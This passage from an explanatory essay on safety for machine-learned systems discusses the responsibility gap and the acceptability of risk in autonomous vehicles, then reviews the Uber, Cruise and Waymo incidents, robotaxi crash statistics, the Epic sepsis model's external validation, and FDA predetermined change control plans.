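### Releasing a function that is known to fail

A developer whose detector may miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres knows before release that the detector will miss people. Waymo has said it has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects that people should be planning for a world in which no car kills anyone. This is a reasonable aim for road policy, but as a condition for release it would rule out every car, including those with human drivers.

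Manufacturers sell image sensors with a known failure rate, and few people object if the rate is low enough. A learned function is comparable as long as the developer knows only how often it fails, but not once the developer also knows under what conditions it fails. A sensor can break in front of anyone, whereas a detector that misses people in reflective clothing consistently endangers the people who wear it. A carmaker that discovers this and releases the automatic braking system unchanged is in much the same position as one that ships a known programming fault.

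This creates a bad incentive, because a developer who never looks for patterns won't find any. Koopman describes a similar weakness in the recall system. Regulators order recalls for specific defects, so a vehicle model with an unusually high crash rate still counts as safe enough if nobody can identify the reason. A safety case should therefore show how hard the developer looked for patterns and which ones the developer found.

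Medicines are another common comparison. Regulators approve drugs with known side effects, and the manufacturer usually can't say which patients a drug will harm. But patients are warned and can refuse the drug. The shuttle's passengers have roughly the same choice, because the operator can inform them and they can travel some other way, but someone crossing the street in front of the shuttle can't refuse the risk.

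In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a New York Times op-ed in which a neurosurgeon takes the medical comparison further. Researchers end a trial early if the treatment works so well that giving other patients a placebo would be unethical, and the neurosurgeon sees a similar imperative to expand the use of driverless cars. Schneier says the op-ed sounds as if Waymo had paid for it. The analogy is also imperfect because a robotaxi company chooses its own streets, whereas a typical drug trial assigns patients at random. Every software update also changes the robotaxi, while a drug stays the same after its trial.

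### Who is responsible for a death?

In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, a roundtable by Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues (2021), Koopman defines an autonomous vehicle as one for which nobody has real-time responsibility. He doesn't count a vehicle as autonomous if people can blame someone in the car or monitoring it remotely for the mistake that led to a crash. By this definition, an autonomous vehicle has no driver to hold responsible.

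The manufacturer is the obvious alternative. But Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, argue that it may not meet the usual conditions for moral responsibility, which go back to Aristotle:

- The control condition requires that the action reflect the person's intentions. Designers can't write down everything they intend a self-driving car to do, so its behaviour may not reflect what they wanted.
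- The epistemic condition (from the Greek for knowledge) requires that the person understand the action and its likely consequences. A network might give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next, which looks the same to a human, it might give 26%, and 67% for a road sign. Nobody could have foreseen that particular change.

The resulting "responsibility gap" is the difference between helping to cause harm and having enough control to deserve blame for it.

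This argument is compatible with the previous one if the two concern different decisions. They seem to conflict because a manufacturer that knows its detector is insufficient can hardly plead ignorance when the detector misses someone. The manufacturer couldn't foresee this particular death, but it knew it was exposing the public to a risk, and it had full control over whether to release the car. It can therefore be responsible for imposing the risk even if it isn't to blame, in the usual sense, for the detector's error. Burton and colleagues also note that negligent ignorance is no excuse, which matters if the manufacturer avoided looking for patterns.

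The victim's family may care more about compensation. Burton and colleagues describe a "liability gap" in the general English common law of negligence. If a bus driver negligently injures a pedestrian, the driver's employer has to pay even if it did nothing wrong. If the employer replaces the driver with an automated shuttle, this rule no longer applies, because a machine isn't a legal person and can't commit a civil wrong. The pedestrian would have to show that the company itself was careless, for example in choosing or maintaining the shuttle. Burton and colleagues propose "tech neutrality" to narrow this gap and avoid perverse incentives for businesses deciding whether to adopt a technology. This gap is much easier to close than the moral one, because a legislature can require somebody to pay regardless of fault.

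To narrow the moral gap, they propose "reflective equilibrium", a method taken mainly from the philosopher John Rawls. Engineers, lawyers and others who know the traffic and won't profit from the outcome would judge specific borderline cases, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to get around an obstacle. They would compare these judgements with their moral principles and with what is technically possible, and revise either side until the two are consistent. The manufacturer would then have decided deliberately how the car should behave, and could answer for that decision.

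Burton and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't cover responsibility for what happens after the design phase, and that regulators would ideally oversee it. It also helps only where people disagree about what the car should do. Everyone agrees that the car should have braked for the pedestrian to whom SMIRK's detector gave a score of 0.40, and deliberation would not have raised that score.

### Acceptance is not the same as acceptability

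Even if everyone agreed on who should pay, someone would still have to decide whether the risk is acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Taebi's distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. A risk is socially accepted if an organisation, a market or a majority tolerates it. That doesn't make it ethically acceptable, since people may tolerate a risk only because they don't know about it or have no alternative.

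The distinction affects several of the arguments above. Koopman's example of the school crossings is mainly a prediction of what the public would accept. Showing that the public would be right takes a further argument, such as one about fairness to children. Similarly, many people are afraid of self-driving technology, but their fear doesn't prove that the risk is too high.

According to van Lier and colleagues, residual risk is acceptable only under three conditions:

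- It is limited. Besides probability and severity, this depends on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks add up.
- It is justified. This depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation.
- The assessment is modifiable, so that people can revise it when new risks appear.

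The three conditions were written for robots that keep learning new behaviour after release, which are harder to predict than a detector with fixed parameters. But none of the conditions depends on continued learning, and they fit the shuttle well. They don't define how low a risk has to be to count as limited, so they supplement a numerical criterion rather than replace it.

*Away from Trolley Problems* uses a similar set of questions from the philosopher Hansson. He distinguishes the people exposed to a risk from those who benefit and those who decide, and asks whether the exposed people benefit, whether they have a say, whether they have the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker gains from exposing others. The shuttle's passengers do fairly well on these questions. A pedestrian on the route may get no benefit and has no say, while the developer sets the validation targets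 and earns money from the release.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which is about military AI, argues that governing and legislative bodies should set risk thresholds, rather than technologists. The same principle applies to roads, but legislatures have so far mostly written phrases like "competent and careful" and left the thresholds to others.

Van Lier and colleagues propose that a group of specialists, regulators, ethicists and other stakeholders decide whether a robot's risk is acceptable, unacceptable or acceptable under certain conditions. The operator would then introduce the robot in stages, starting in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, and could stop at any point. Insurance could compensate people harmed by a malfunctioning robot. This plan is sensible for a museum, which knows its staff and can limit where the robot goes. It suits a public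 road less well, because nobody has a list of the people affected and most of them can't stay away. Van Lier and colleagues also leave open who would be responsible for overseeing the stages.

### Does waiting cost lives?

All these objections are reasons for delay, and delay has victims too. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, tried to estimate how many. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises two of their scenarios:

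| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until automated cars drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars improve with experience and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was then president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and says he had no influence on the research.

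Agreement across 500 scenarios is weaker evidence than it may seem because they all come from the same model. RAND says the model doesn't predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve. Users supply those assumptions, and the model calculates the deaths. The description of the online version of RAND's *Enemy of Good* calls the forces involved "deeply uncertain".

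The most important assumption is that early release makes the cars better. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If automated cars drove 5% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 185 deaths a year. If they drove 80% of the miles and were 90% safer, they would prevent about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes later, and early release contributes to that later benefit only to the extent that it speeds up improvement or adoption.

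Kalra and Groves think it implausible that self-driving cars could improve quickly without widespread use. That was a reasonable view in 2017, but by 2020 Waymo had driven far more miles in simulation than on public roads. More driving on real roads doesn't guarantee rapid improvement either, because most of the dangerous surprises may never repeat.

It is also hard to know whether a car is 10% safer than human drivers. Measuring a death rate that precisely takes billions of miles of driving, so a developer that believes its car is 10% safer may be releasing one that is 10% more dangerous. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted method for telling when a car has reached a given level of safety.

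Koopman's article doesn't mention the RAND study, but several of his objections apply to it. He warns that cheap robotaxis could increase traffic and draw passengers away from safer public transport, and he would rather count deaths per person than per mile. If cars are 10% safer per mile, an 11% increase in driving would cancel the benefit, but if they are 90% safer, driving would have to grow tenfold. The objection is therefore serious just after an early release and weak later on. Kalra and Groves did include changes in the amount of driving in their model.

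Koopman also objects to comparing new robotaxis with the average driver. If a careful driver with a risk a quarter below average switched to a car 10% safer than the average driver, their risk would rise by about a fifth. Releasing the cars early could still save lives overall if the worst drivers switched first, but nothing in the scenario ensures that they would.

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Koopman says there is no reason to wait for perfection once a car meets all the thresholds. Kalra expects the right time to deploy to be somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", partly because a public backlash after one crash could stop the industry. They disagree mainly about what to require of a car besides a lower death total. Koopman has the better case here, because the model counts deaths without distinguishing who dies. But each of his thresholds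 needs its own evidence, and for small groups of road users that evidence could take years to collect.

Bailey and Erickson (2019) object to this comparison in *Selling AI*, arguing that promoters' talk of lives saved has largely silenced discussion of other ways to make roads safer. RAND's model does compare a future with automated cars to one without them, rather than to one with lower speed limits or better crossings. These measures are compatible with automated cars, and a city can build a crossing without first proving how often a neural network fails.

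## What have systems in service shown?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 270 million miles without anyone at the wheel, which is enough to compare some of their crash rates with those of human drivers. Official reports on individual incidents are better for finding out what goes wrong, because they often record what the software computed moment by moment.

### Tempe, 2018

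The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, kept changing its classification of her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, explains why those changes mattered.

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever the software changed an object's type, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were and that vehicles and bicycles would usually follow their lane. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, the software did not predict that the woman would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when she had already been walking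 steadily across the road for more than four seconds.

Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, then brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. After the delay, hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually and hit her at 39 mph. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. Police determined that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Full braking from the start of the delay would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 15 mph, even if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond.

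The car had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during tests to avoid possible radar interference. Uber had also earlier reduced the crew from two operators to one. That left a single operator to intervene, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

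Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally come across people crossing between junctions. Uber trained its operators for this, so it knew about the danger, but it had not written a software requirement to address it.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a driverless Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the accident from two reports that Cruise commissioned:

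1. About eight seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the woman stepped into the crosswalk ahead. A learned function predicted that she would leave the robotaxi's lane in time, so the robotaxi kept accelerating.
2. At 2.9 seconds, a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her. The robotaxi's camera recorded this, but within a second the software had stopped tracking her reliably.
3. At 0.78 seconds she was in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at once would have avoided her, but the software didn't command it for another half second.
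4. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. The software classified the impact as a side collision.
5. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the robotaxi began to pull over, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet.

The woman's legs were visible to one of the cameras throughout. The robotaxi stopped only because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the robotaxi was already moving again.

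The engineers Cruise hired found no hardware or software failure. Pulling over was a safety measure meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise filed with NHTSA, says the problem could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Koopman finds that the woman in this accident was at least partly on the robotaxi's bonnet before it ran over her. If he is right, a developer who tested the repair only with people lying on the road could miss similar accidents.

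Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The review behind this estimate took about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, and the estimate still spans a factor of ten.

Cruise kept its fleet running during those weeks and failed to tell regulators and the press clearly and promptly about the dragging. California suspended its permits on 24 October. Koopman argues that the service shut down more because of the poor disclosure than because of the accident.

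### School buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, covers 3,067 vehicles and traces the behaviour to a software update.

Waymo's software had long contained a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified cars waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and they moved off. The feature wasn't known to have caused this problem before. The recall report doesn't state whether the new prediction method involved retraining, but retraining a predictor could have the same effect. Tests of the predictions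 alone might have shown an improvement and missed the fault.

Waymo installed a correction in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five violations may not yet have received the update.

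That explanation can't account for the later incidents. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

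In at least one of the later incidents, the immediate cause was instead a remote assistant's mistake. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had stopped correctly, but Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer from an assistant could allow it to proceed.

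### Freeway construction zones, 2026

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on freeways, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Some cars had not recognised the construction zone, and some had prioritised avoiding another hazard.

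Seven cars made the same mistake in one day, as one would expect in a fleet that shares its software. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo halted freeway service nationwide and issued another recall for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries from those events.

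### Which of these errors did learning cause?

| Incident | Functional insufficiency | Triggering condition | Principle | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Unstable classification; path prediction that discarded an object's history | Someone pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk | 1 and 4 | Distracted operator, weak oversight |
| Cruise | Lost track of a pedestrian; misclassified the impact; pulled over without knowing where she was | Another car throwing someone into the lane | 4 | Poor disclosure, fleet kept running |
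| Waymo, school buses | Put clearing the way for a bus above staying stopped | A bus that the updated software judged to be held up | 4 | A remote assistant's wrong answer |
| Waymo, freeways | Missed construction zones; put other hazards first | Closed ramps and coned-off lanes | 2 and 3 | None that the recall report names |

Errors in perception or prediction contributed to all four cases, and learned functions probably produced many of these errors. But in each case, another design decision helped turn the error into dangerous behaviour. For example, Uber's software discarded an object's history, and Cruise's made the car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed stopped. Engineers could have used ordinary hazard analysis to examine these decisions, as well as the restart that cleared the fault records on the Boeing 777.

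This is partly encouraging, because the old methods still apply to much of the system. But the four cases may exaggerate the point, because investigators can describe a bad rule in a sentence but have much less to describe when an error is spread over millions of parameters.

### Do driverless cars crash less often than people?

Waymo publishes the most data. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Waymo's table for the same period gives 357 fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 55 fewer with a serious injury or worse. From each pair of figures one can work out roughly how many crashes the cars had, and how much chance could have affected the result:

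| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo, about | Human benchmark, about | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 185 | 1,026 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Airbag deployed | 78 | 435 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the human benchmark, which are harder to estimate. Police never hear about many minor crashes involving human drivers, whereas Waymo has to report its own, so analysts adjust the human figures upwards. Analysts also have to compare similar roads, so Waymo uses human crash rates from surface streets. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

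The benchmark also describes average drivers rather than careful ones. If careful drivers had a quarter fewer injury crashes than average, Waymo would have 76% fewer than careful drivers, compared with 82% fewer than average drivers. Comparing Waymo with newer cars changes the result even less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with driver assistance.

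An earlier paper covered 56.7 million miles and separated the crashes by type. According to Waymo's summary, injury crashes fell by 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 96% at intersections. These data suggest that pedestrians are safer too, which an overall fall in deaths would not establish. They don't show whether smaller groups, such as road workers or wheelchair users, are equally well protected.

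Waymo employees wrote or helped to write much of this research, so independent results matter. IIHS compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places and years. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. They had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where Waymo was new and had probably driven few miles. The 68% figure doesn't contradict Waymo's 82%, because most police-reportable crashes injure nobody. An early Waymo study of 7.1 million miles found only 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

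*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types for all American driverless operators with the mix for human drivers. If intersection crashes fall more than other crashes, they should make up a smaller share of the total, and the study's results agree with Waymo's on this point. The method can't show whether any operator crashes less often than people do.

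Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had three or four over that distance. Waymo had roughly three crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, and anywhere from none to three of them may have been fatal. If none were, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, which only just matches the low end of the human range. If one was, the bound would be about 1.7. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, according to Quartz (2026).

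There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers in the same cities. However, that evidence covers many successive versions of the software, and it is of little use for judging other companies' cars. It also barely reflects the school-bus problem, because none of those incidents caused a collision.

Crash counts don't measure how carefully a car drove. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. A careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared.

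### The sepsis alarm

Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

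One likely reason is that Epic's labels defined sepsis partly through billing codes, which record what hospitals charge for rather than when a patient falls ill. This is a gap in the specification, similar to letting image labellers decide who counts as a pedestrian. The hospital's patients may also have differed from those in the training data.

Epic revised the model in 2022, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Later research at Michigan found that the original model's AUC was 0.62 for scores given before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and close to 0.5, the level of chance, for scores given before doctors had begun to act on their own suspicions. The model had apparently learned in part from what doctors were already doing, so even a correct warning could come after the doctor had ordered the tests, when it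 was of little use.

Researchers could learn this from Michigan's data because the hospital eventually found out which patients had sepsis. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian but drives past without hitting anyone, there may be no record of the failure.

### Monitoring the claims in the safety case

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, connects monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in that case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence contradicts the claim, and the developer has to change the system or the argument.

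Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that its robotaxis pull away from a stopped school bus too early at most once in 10,000 encounters, and that the fleet meets 2,000 such buses a week. The developer would expect at most 0.2 violations a week. One violation is weak evidence against the claim, since a fleet that just met it would have at least one in about 18% of weeks. Such a fleet would have three in a week only about once in 900 weeks, so if that happens the developer should treat the claim as false.

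An SPI can also measure something that comes before the violation. Waymo, for example, could have measured how often a car waiting at a school bus classified itself as blocking the bus. Waymo says the August release caused such classifications, so this number might have risen as soon as the release reached the fleet. But a developer has to choose the measurement beforehand, and would probably have chosen this one only after a hazard analysis that considered the feature and school buses together. The fleet's overall crash rate would have been useless as an SPI for this claim.

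The UN rules of 2026 also require monitoring after release, but someone still has to decide what to do with the results. The first school-bus event that Waymo later identified was on 22 September 2025. Waymo decided on a correction 38 days after the event, finished installing it after 56 days and decided on a recall after 71 days. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo's recall report mentions no such restriction.

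Restricting the operating domain is usually the quickest protection, because it doesn't require understanding the cause. Waymo did this with its freeway restrictions, and again when it found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA's (2026) acknowledgement of that recall, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while the permanent remedy was still in development.

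Before it decided on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The comparison can show how serious a problem is, but it is a poor reason to tolerate one, because a car that is much safer than human drivers on average can still have a defect that its manufacturer knows how to remove.

### When a repair creates new errors

Suppose a developer retrains a pedestrian detector and tests the old and new versions on the same 10,000 pedestrians. The old version misses 100 and the new one misses 80, but only 20 people are in both groups. The new version detects 80 people whom the old one missed, and misses 60 whom the old one detected. If most of those 60 are road workers, the developer has made the road more dangerous for them, even though the new version misses fewer people overall.

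The developer should therefore look at the individual changes as well as the totals, and repeat the tests that supported each claim the update could affect. For the August release, that would have meant testing the whole car's behaviour at school buses, even though nobody had changed the rule about stopping for them. Fixed test sets catch old errors that return, but the developer also needs new scenarios.

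A developer can also run the new version in the background of cars in service and compare its decisions with those of the version in control. This is inexpensive and uses real traffic, but the comparison becomes unreliable once the two versions choose different actions, because other road users react only to what the car did. A gradual release limits the number of people exposed to any remaining problems, but a rare problem may not appear during a short rollout. Waymo released its school-bus correction in stages over 12 days, and many of the incidents that worried NHTSA came months later.

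### Approving updates in advance

If a regulator has to review every retrained version, the manufacturer may leave a known weakness in place to avoid the delay. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, express authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application.

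According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), a plan has three parts:

- A description of the modifications, which specifies what the manufacturer may change.
- A modification protocol, which explains how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
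- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

For a sepsis alarm, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model every year on each hospital's own patients. It might require the new version to detect at least as many cases as the old one, with no more false alarms, on recent patients not included in the training data. It could apply the same test to each age group, and keep the old version in service if the new one failed. Giving the device a different purpose, such as recommending antibiotics, would normally require a new application.

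The FDA therefore approves a procedure before anyone knows what model it will produce. This works well if the acceptance tests measure what matters to patients. If a plan had judged updates to Epic's model by their AUC for sepsis as defined by billing codes, a new version could have passed every year and still given warnings too late.
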